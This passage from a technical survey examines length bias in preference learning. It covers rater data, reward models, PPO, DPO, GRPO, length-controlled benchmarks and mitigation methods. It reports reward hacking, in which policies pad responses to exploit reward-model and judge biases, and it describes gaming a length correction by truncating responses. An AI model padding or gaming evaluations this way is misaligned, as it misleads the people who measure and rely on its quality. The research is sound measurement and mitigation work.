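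Even in this narrow range, the policies learned to write summaries near the upper limit, because raters preferred them. At equal lengths, raters' estimated preference for the policies' summaries over the reference summaries was about 5 percentage points smaller. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

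An assistant that answers any request has no natural range of lengths. Some questions need one word and others several pages, so no single cap would suit them all. The longest response in HH-RLHF, the public dataset of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, has 10,991 characters according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), while a 48-token summary has roughly 200.

### How often the longer response wins

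The comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released allow a fairly clean estimate because in some of them both summaries came from the same policy, so the longer one can't win merely because a better model wrote it. Raters chose the longer summary in 54% of pairs from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries, 57% of pairs from its 6.7-billion-parameter counterpart, and 56% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human comparisons. The researchers themselves chose the longer summary about as often in the 1.3-billion-parameter model's pairs, at 55.5%, with a standard error of about 4 points.

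*RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives the average length in tokens of the preferred and rejected responses in several other open datasets. Language models wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. People judged them in the first two, and GPT-4 judged them in UltraFeedback. SHP consists of comments written by Reddit users, with votes as the measure of preference.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Difference |
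|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 82.2 | 73.6 | 12% |
| HelpSteer | People | 116.4 | 89.3 | 30% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 279.5 | 211.1 | 32% |
| SHP | People | 173.6 | 88.8 | 95% |

These averages do not show how often the longer response wins, since a few very long winners can raise the average. The SHP figure also describes unusually clear cases, because the researchers kept only pairs in which one comment's score was more than twice the other's. For HH-RLHF, *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports an even smaller gap of 2.87 words, or 16 characters, and calls the link between length and being chosen modest.

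Judges can also prefer shorter responses. In *ProDS* (2025), a method for selecting training data, GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to the WizardLM test set, a collection of instructions for language models. The responses it preferred were 7% shorter than those it rejected. Not every judge therefore prefers longer responses on every set of prompts, and a reward model trained on one set of prompts can carry over a preference that does not fit another.

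### Why raters choose it

A longer response usually contains more information. Stiennon and colleagues told their raters to look first at whether a summary captured the essence of the post. Conciseness was fifth on a list of six qualities, and the instructions gave more weight to those near the top. When raters scored summaries on separate qualities, coverage (how much of the important information a summary contains) correlated strongly with the overall score across models. A summary of 24 to 48 tokens nearly always leaves out something important that a longer one could include.

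Raters gave the first three sentences of news articles 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality and the reference summaries 5.54. The opening sentences were also about 50% longer, averaging 475 characters against 314. Using a linear regression, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the opening sentences would have scored 5.68 if they had been as short as the references. On that estimate, length accounts for about four fifths of the difference. Longer summaries also received higher scores for coverage, so raters may have been responding to the added content rather than to length itself.

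*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the appeal of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which does depend on length. The researchers tested this by instructing language models to answer in different styles, such as staying relevant to the core of the question or giving a verbose answer full of trivial information and unrelated details. They concluded that length affects a judge's choice by changing the information mass.

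On this account, a longer response has no advantage over a shorter one that is equally informative and desirable. But a judge that favors more information can reward a digression, even if the information it adds is trivial. The experiments used language models as judges, and a human rater who is tired of reading may react differently to the same digression.

### From a preference to a bonus per token

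Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large difference in scores. Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good responses in which one is about 100 tokens longer, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula, run in reverse, gives the gap between the two scores:

$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

If the reward model fits this as a straight line, each extra token adds about 0.004 to the score. A response with 400 extra tokens then gets a bonus of 1.62, and the predicted chance that a rater chooses it is

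$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.62}} \approx 0.83.$$

The two responses are still equally good. The training data contained a 60% preference at 100 tokens, and the rest of the preference comes from linear extrapolation.

The bonus can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose raters would choose response A over response B 80% of the time if the two were the same length. A's score should then be higher by ln 4, or 1.39. If B is 400 tokens longer, its bonus of 1.62 exceeds that difference, and the reward model gives B a 56% chance of winning, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to write B.

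A reward model learns to favor longer responses because doing so lowers its training loss. If raters prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, a model that ignores length and gives each response a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. Giving the longer one a probability of 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. The reduction is small, but the model can use length on any pair where the lengths differ. Length is also easier to detect than accuracy, because it depends only on the response. To learn that raters like accurate summaries, the model has to compare each statement with the original post, and for an assistant's answers it may need facts that aren't in the prompt.

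A reward model can learn to favor length even if no rater cares about it. Suppose raters choose whichever response answers more of the question, and the fuller answers in the training data are usually longer. A model that can't reliably tell a useful paragraph from padding will then predict the raters' choices fairly well from length. Its errors are hard to notice while new responses resemble the training data, but they appear when a response is long for another reason, such as repetition.

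A real reward model's score need not change linearly with length. A neural network can learn that the second hundred tokens matter less than the first, or that length helps in an explanation and hurts in a yes-or-no answer. Stiennon and colleagues' ratings of news summaries show how much the value of extra text can vary. For the reference summaries, an additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.14 points higher on the seven-point scale. For summaries by the smaller policy trained on human comparisons, which were about half as long, the increase was 1.28 points. But a network can learn where the benefit ends only if the comparisons include responses that are too long. Otherwise, its scores for such responses are extrapolations, as in the worked example.

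### An edit that makes a summary shorter

The share of pairs in which a reward model scores the longer response higher is a poor test of length bias. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model favoured the longer one 60% of the time, compared with 57% for raters. An unbiased reward model could also appear to exaggerate the raters' preference in this way. Individual raters make random errors, which pull their figure toward 50%, whereas a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. In the worked example, a model that reproduced the raters' 60% preference for the longer response would still score that response higher in every pair.

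In a more direct test, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other raters compare the two versions without knowing which one was edited. When the edit made the summary shorter, these raters preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The researchers concluded that their reward models were biased towards longer summaries.

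A more detailed breakdown in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the same reward model and also covers edits that lengthened the summary.

| Effect of the edit on length | Raters prefer the edit | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 1.3-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |

Both reward models nearly matched the raters on edits that added text but fell 10 to 13 points short on edits that removed it. If they were simply poor at recognising small improvements, they should have fallen short by a similar amount on both kinds of edit. The larger model did only slightly better on the shortening edits, so within this range, increasing model size did little to correct the bias.

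The raters, too, preferred the edit less often when it shortened the summary. They may have a milder form of the same bias, or the shortening edits may have been smaller improvements. Judging from the averages in the appendix, only about a quarter of all the edits made a summary shorter. People mostly tried to improve the summaries by adding to them, so a reward model trained on edits like these gets few examples of improvement by cutting.

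In another test, Stiennon and colleagues doubled the length of a summary without adding content, by comparing a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58.4% of the time. The test exposed a gap in what the reward model had learned, but it didn't measure how often that gap mattered, because a policy was unlikely to write such summaries before training.

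### Preference or error

Length bias is defined relative to what quality warrants, but researchers disagree about whether length is part of quality. Stiennon and colleagues called length a confounding factor, meaning something that distorts a comparison of quality. They also wrote that the target length is implicitly part of the task, since a longer or shorter summary may be better depending on how one weighs coverage against conciseness. For a reader who wants more coverage, a longer summary that provides it is better, and a reward model that scores it higher is scoring correctly.

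One of their comparisons shows how hard it can be to separate the two. A woman had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, and about trouble with her bridesmaids. The first summary used 26 words and mentioned the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The second used 14 words and was accurate, but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the longer summary and three the shorter. The majority may have cared more about coverage than accuracy, or some of them may have missed the mistake, and the recorded choices would be the same either way.

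Medical advice can be judged by a firmer standard than readers' preferences. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities that affect safety. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but longer answers did not rate higher on these qualities. Bradley-Terry scores were negatively associated with them, for both short and long case descriptions. Inaccurate and harmful answers were much more common on the longer cases, while cautious responses, such as referring the patient elsewhere or declining to answer, remained rare.

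This is good evidence that people can be wrong by their own standards when they prefer the longer answer, since hardly anyone would knowingly trade safety for detail. It is weaker evidence that length causes the mistake, because a longer answer may win by sounding confident or explaining more. Some of its explanations may be useful even when the answer as a whole is less safe. To isolate length, one would have to vary it while keeping the advice the same, as repeating the title did for summaries.

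The raters' choices and the reward model's scores can also go wrong separately. Raters may rightly prefer a longer answer because it contains a fact they need, and the reward model may then wrongly give the same credit to an answer that is longer because of repetition. The shortening edits revealed this kind of error, since raters recognised improvements that the reward model's scores did not reflect. If raters mistake length for thoroughness, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still reward padding. Checking its predictions against more choices by the same raters would not reveal this problem. Detecting it would require raters with more time or expertise, or an independent check on the content.

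A length-controlled win rate estimates how often people would prefer a model's responses if both responses in each comparison were equally long. This gives a fairer picture of quality if length mostly adds padding. But some of the information that readers want takes more words, and the adjustment also removes credit for that information. Corrections to the reward model have the same problem, because a fixed penalty per token lowers an answer's score as much for a necessary warning as for a repeated sentence of the same length.

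## What training against the reward does to length and to measured quality

When a policy trains against a reward model with length bias, its responses get longer and its average reward rises. The reward alone cannot show whether the responses also got better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama language model with PPO on three public helpfulness datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with preferences taken from StackExchange upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses and no human choices. A language model wrote both responses in each pair, and the one written under instructions to be, for example, unhelpful counts as rejected.

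### Rewards at equal length

For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model, drew eight responses to each prompt and correlated the responses' scores with their lengths. All eight responses answer the same prompt, so the correlations are not merely due to some questions needing longer answers. They then trained a policy against each reward model, starting from a model that had only learned to imitate example responses.

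| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Rise in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise among responses of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
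| Share of the rise not due to longer responses | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last two rows come from sorting the responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average rewards within each band. If training had only moved responses from a low-scoring short band to a high-scoring long one, the averages within the bands would not have changed. This is nearly what happened on WebGPT.

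The 2% figure is fragile because few WebGPT responses from before training were as long as those from after it. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the trained policy's responses shorter. The share rose to 15% on WebGPT and fell to 19% on RLCD. Stack had the largest share in both versions, at 53% and 57%. Its responses were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy could gain little reward by lengthening them.

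The calculation also credits length with the effects of any other changes that accompany it. For example, one WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails and explained over several sentences why the other options were wrong, which made the answer both much longer and better.

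### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content. For a response of $n$ tokens and a target length $L$, the reward is

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The WebGPT target is 156 tokens, so any response of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and any response of 156 tokens scores 1. The researchers compared the resulting policies with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset, using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated raters built on OpenAI's language models. Each cell gives the win rate against the starting model and, in brackets, the average length in tokens.

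| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement. On WebGPT and RLCD, however, picking the longest of eight responses produced longer text than the length-trained policy did, and that text won less often, so the simulated raters were not simply choosing the longer text. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, explains the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under that model, so a policy that has to write more may learn to write more descriptive answers.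 Without the penalty, responses on these two datasets became longer still and won less often.

In these experiments, the learned reward models achieved little that a crude formula could not, at least on this measure. Simulated raters, not people, compared the responses, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these raters may themselves favour length. The formula also had an advantage over the reward models, because the researchers chose target lengths that stopped responses from becoming too long. All the policies came from one small model, although a reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate.

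PPO did not lengthen responses when the reward model was trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. That model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. A short refusal is often harmless, so this result is expected if the growth in length with other rewards comes from the reward and not from PPO itself. The outputs did eventually begin to look strange, so the harmlessness reward had other weaknesses.

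### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the policy training: a larger KL penalty, a length penalty added to the reward, leaving long responses out of the updates, and rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation. On WebGPT, rescaling reduced the average length from 230 tokens to 128. Simulated raters preferred the rescaled policy's responses to those of standard PPO 49% of the time on WebGPT and 41% on RLCD. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and leaving out long responses worked only on WebGPT; on the other datasets, these two changes stopped the reward from rising. Every policy that did train still wrote longer responses than the starting model and earned less reward than standard PPO.

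Changing the comparisons had a larger effect on Stack, where the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. The policy trained on the resulting reward model averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same balancing left a reward model that was barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD it reduced the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

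The training records show a possible reason. Over several passes through the data, the reward models remained unsure about most pairs. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward model is the main source of the growth in length.

### Why DPO lengthens responses too

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly, without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

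$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the model it started from, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Both responses in a preference pair have the same prompt, so the last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. What remains is called the implicit reward:

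$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training therefore fits a reward model whose score is computed from the policy's own probabilities.

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, because the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum. A small positive average gain per token therefore gives a longer response a higher score, even without the learned length bonus that a reward model for PPO would need. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO training is sensitive to length. A modified loss produced responses 10% to 40% shorter and did better than earlier methods, especially on reasoning.

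Responses grew longer in experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO). Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on the Reddit summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. Preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. But the DPO policies wrote responses about twice as long on average, and many were longer than nearly anything in the data. Responses were longest when $\beta$ was small, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. Singhal and colleagues also found that responses grew longer under DPO, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. All three increases left responses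 shorter than under PPO.

Park and colleagues corrected the loss by charging $\alpha$ for each token in the reward that the policy maximises. Working through the same derivation with this charge gives

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The plus sign in front of the preferred response's length looks wrong for a penalty, but it has the intended effect. At the start of training the two implicit rewards are zero, so plain DPO gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.5. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer. The added term is 1 and the probability becomes 0.73, so the loss treats the choice as already largely explained by length and the update is only about half as large. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the probability falls to 0.27 and the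 update is about one and a half times as large. The policy therefore learns most from the pairs in which raters chose the shorter response.

With this term, responses were only slightly longer than the starting model's. Overall win rates, which GPT-4 judged against the preferred responses in the data, hardly changed. But among policies that wrote equally long responses, the corrected loss raised win rates by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Standard DPO reached its best win rate on dialogue within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its responses had almost doubled in length, and then stopped improving. The corrected version improved steadily over two passes. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO exploits length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features of what people prefer.

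Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset. On responses written by the trained policies, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation, which they interpret as a bias that appears outside the training data. But part of this link is arithmetic. A policy tends to choose tokens that it now considers more likely than the starting model did, so on its own responses the logarithms are positive on average, and their sum grows with the number of tokens. The doubling in length is stronger evidence of exploitation, but it comes from two datasets and one model size, and Park and colleagues say the effect of scale is unclear.

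### Growth from averaging the loss

Responses can also lengthen when the reward has no length bias. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Developers often use GRPO on mathematics or code, where a program checks the answer and gives no credit for length.

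In its original form, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response and then over the responses. An incorrect response with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Correct responses get more credit per token when they are short. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this weighting may explain part of the growth in response length that developers had seen while training reasoning models. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the argument with a comparison in which a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

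The size of the effect depends on the algorithm and on how often the policy is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds it fairly minor in GRPO, where positive and negative advantages roughly balance within each update, but more pronounced in GSPO, a related algorithm. In GSPO, responses tend to get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low.

Removing the division by length solves this problem but, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), makes the updates noisier. Another algorithm, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this gives incorrect responses more influence on the update if they are longer on average than correct ones. Averaging within each response avoids that imbalance but gives a response of 50 tokens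 as much weight as one of 5,000.

This flaw may also have affected the PPO experiments. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, and Singhal and colleagues used a code library that the paper cites as typical. The flaw is unlikely to be the main cause of the growth in length they saw, because their policy trained for harmlessness did not write longer responses. The two causes need separate corrections, since changing the average does not remove the extra credit a reward model gives for length, and a better reward model does not increase the small penalty for long mistakes.

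### Win rates at equal length

Developers usually evaluate a trained policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a rater or an AI judge prefers its response to a baseline's. If the rater or AI judge also favours longer responses, a policy that has learned to pad its responses will appear to have improved.

Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a logistic regression to their raters' choices. Its inputs were the identities of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. That logarithm is 0 when the lengths are equal, so setting it to 0 gives the estimated preference at equal length. This adjustment lowered their largest policy's win rate against the reference summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%. At every length they examined, the policy also did better than the model trained only to imitate summaries. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023)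 takes a similar approach and notes its main weakness, that the estimate depends on how well the regression models the effect of length on preference.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) handles length during the rating instead. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, raters had to judge the first as if its limit were 100 tokens and the second as if its limit were 200, and choose the one that was better for its limit. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings, so the researchers did not need to correct for it. The method relies on raters being able to make this judgment, and it doesn't help with comparisons already collected.

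AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models with prompts to be concise, to answer normally, or to give as much detail as possible, and found that the choice of prompt could easily change the results.

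| Model | Raw win rate: concise, normal, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, normal, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

To get the length-controlled figures, Dubois and colleagues fitted the judge's preferences with this formula for the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

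$$P = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{n_m - n_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The first two terms, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$, represent the general strength of the two models. In the length term, $n_m$ and $n_b$ are the lengths of the responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between those lengths, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the size of the length effect. Tanh levels off at 1, so the hundredth extra sentence adds less than the first. The last term allows for instructions that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate comes from dropping the length term and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

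Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.2$, and its length effect $\phi$ is 1. On an instruction of average difficulty, where the last term is zero, it writes a response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, its probability of winning is $\sigma(0.56)$, or 64%. Without the length term, the probability would be $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45%. A response three standard deviations longer than the baseline's would raise the 64% only to 69%.

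The correction raised a GPT-4 version from June 2023 that wrote short responses from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places on the leaderboard. It lowered an open model trained with DPO, whose entry used the best of 16 responses, from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on preferences lost the most places, which is consistent with their developers having tuned them to AlpacaEval's bias.

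They then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). It suggests that the AI judge had given more weight to length than the visitors did. It doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, because people also favour length and the visitors' votes weren't corrected for it.

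A developer can still exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the bad results to shortness, so a raw win rate of 3.7% became a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Penalising large length effects in the fit reduced the length-controlled figure to 12.2%.

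### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes, with one strength score per model. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of the responses to this fit: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

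$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right),$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the models, $z_k$ is the difference between the responses on feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The fit estimates the strengths and the effects together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

The difference in length between two responses is divided by the sum of their lengths before further normalisation. A gap of 20 tokens therefore becomes 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens.

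Length mattered far more than any of the formatting features. When the fit included all four features, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

### What the correction may take away

Length control can remove credit for useful content, because a regression can separate length from quality only if the two vary separately in the data. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which lengthens an answer to a reasoning question and can also improve it. They describe their analysis as observational and leave randomised trials, which would vary length deliberately, to future work.

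Dubois and colleagues reply in part by limiting the question to comparisons at equal length, and they acknowledge that wanting such a comparison is an assumption. Someone choosing an assistant to write detailed reports may care more about the raw figure. Reading the raw and length-adjusted figures together is more informative than reading either alone, because the gap between them shows how much a model's standing depends on the length of its responses.

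The prompting experiment is the best evidence that the correction removes something other than ability. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed responses, although the model was the same. After the correction, its win rate varied by 10 points, and Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points when asked for detail. Either the extra detail was useful or the correction left some bias in place. The results don't show which, because nobody checked what the longer responses contained.

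Equalising length also does not correct for other kinds of surface appeal. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models also favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that language models can exploit this on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The paper proposes scoring qualities such as accuracy separately, which made AI judges considerably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

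### The effect in 2025 and 2026

People still vote for longer responses. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), an analysis of Chatbot Arena, reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, about eight times that for headers. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell when the analysis controlled for style, tone and emojis, while Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that uses human votes and adjusts for length and formatting.

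Results for AI judges depend on the model and on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversations. All had a length bias below 0.011, and 17 had one below 0.005. The paper warns against generalising from this result because it used one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length differences.

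*Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one response had been expanded and found much larger effects. Three judges, including a Llama model, favoured the longer response, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter response at −0.12. When the shorter response was a truncated version of the other, every judge chose the complete response at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude could therefore reward completeness without rewarding filler, a distinction that a simple correction for length cannot make.

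A biased judge can also look accurate if its bias rarely leads to a wrong choice in the test. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% would have a bias of 0.2, even if the longer answer were better in most pairs. The paper also tested judges for a related bias towards informative answers about images. They were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

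Reward models trained in the standard way still favour length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length, although its training data contained no explicit preference for longer responses. Policies still exploit this bias. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO training on human preferences doubled the length of responses from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of difficult prompts. With a rescaled reward, responses were 1,178 tokens long and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

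*One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in the scores of reward models that had been trained to have no length bias.

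## Methods for taking length out of the reward

A correction for length bias should lower the scores of padded responses without lowering the scores of responses that have to be long. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the comparisons, changing how the reward model learns from them, and adjusting the scores of a trained reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues added a penalty per token to the policy's loss.

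### Changing the comparisons

Length-balanced sampling removes preference pairs until length no longer predicts the winner. Suppose the two responses differ by about 100 tokens in each of 1,000 pairs, and raters chose the longer one 600 times. Dropping 200 of those 600 pairs leaves 400 wins each for the longer and shorter responses. A bonus for length then no longer reduces the average loss, but a fifth of the data is gone. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data this way, with good results on Stack and poor ones on WebGPT.

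Balancing also discards pairs in which the longer response was better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Bu, Huo and colleagues in which balancing weakened the correlation between reward and length but also made the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences. On prompts where raters favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

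Kim, Oh and Lee add pairs instead of removing them (*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, AAAI 2026). They generate new versions of existing responses to make some pairs with similar content and different lengths, and others with similar lengths and different content. When two responses are equally long, a per-token bonus cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model can reduce its loss only by learning about content. When the content is the same, a length bonus produces a score gap that the content doesn't justify. Kim, Oh and Lee report that the reward model trained on these pairs had less length bias, and that the policy trained against it wrote more concise responses.

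The method depends on changing length without changing content, which is hard to do with a rewriting instruction. For example, *One Bias After Another* lengthens solutions to maths problems with an instruction to add more explanation and context. Many readers would have good reason to prefer the longer version. Training a reward model to disregard the difference would also train it to disregard explanation.

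### Giving length its own part of the model

In 2023, Shen, Zheng and colleagues proposed in *Loose Lips Sink Ships* to train two networks on the same preference pairs. The main expert should learn what raters want, and the bias expert should absorb the effect of length. The researchers add noise to the bias expert's input, which obscures the meaning of the text but leaves its length easy to detect. They combine the two as a product of experts, meaning that the joint prediction is proportional to the product of the two separate probabilities. With the logistic formula, this amounts to adding the score gaps:

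$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\Delta_{\text{main}} + \Delta_{\text{bias}}\right).$$

If the raters' choices imply a gap of 1.0 in favour of a longer response and the bias expert contributes 0.4, the main expert needs to supply only 0.6. The researchers then discard the bias expert and train the policy on the main expert's score. They report that the policy improved regardless of response length. However, this formula does not prevent the main expert from using length too.

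*ODIN*, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, adds that restriction. One language model feeds two output heads, a quality head with score $r_Q$ and a length head with score $r_L$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, let $\Delta r_Q$ and $\Delta r_L$ be the differences between the two responses' scores. The loss is

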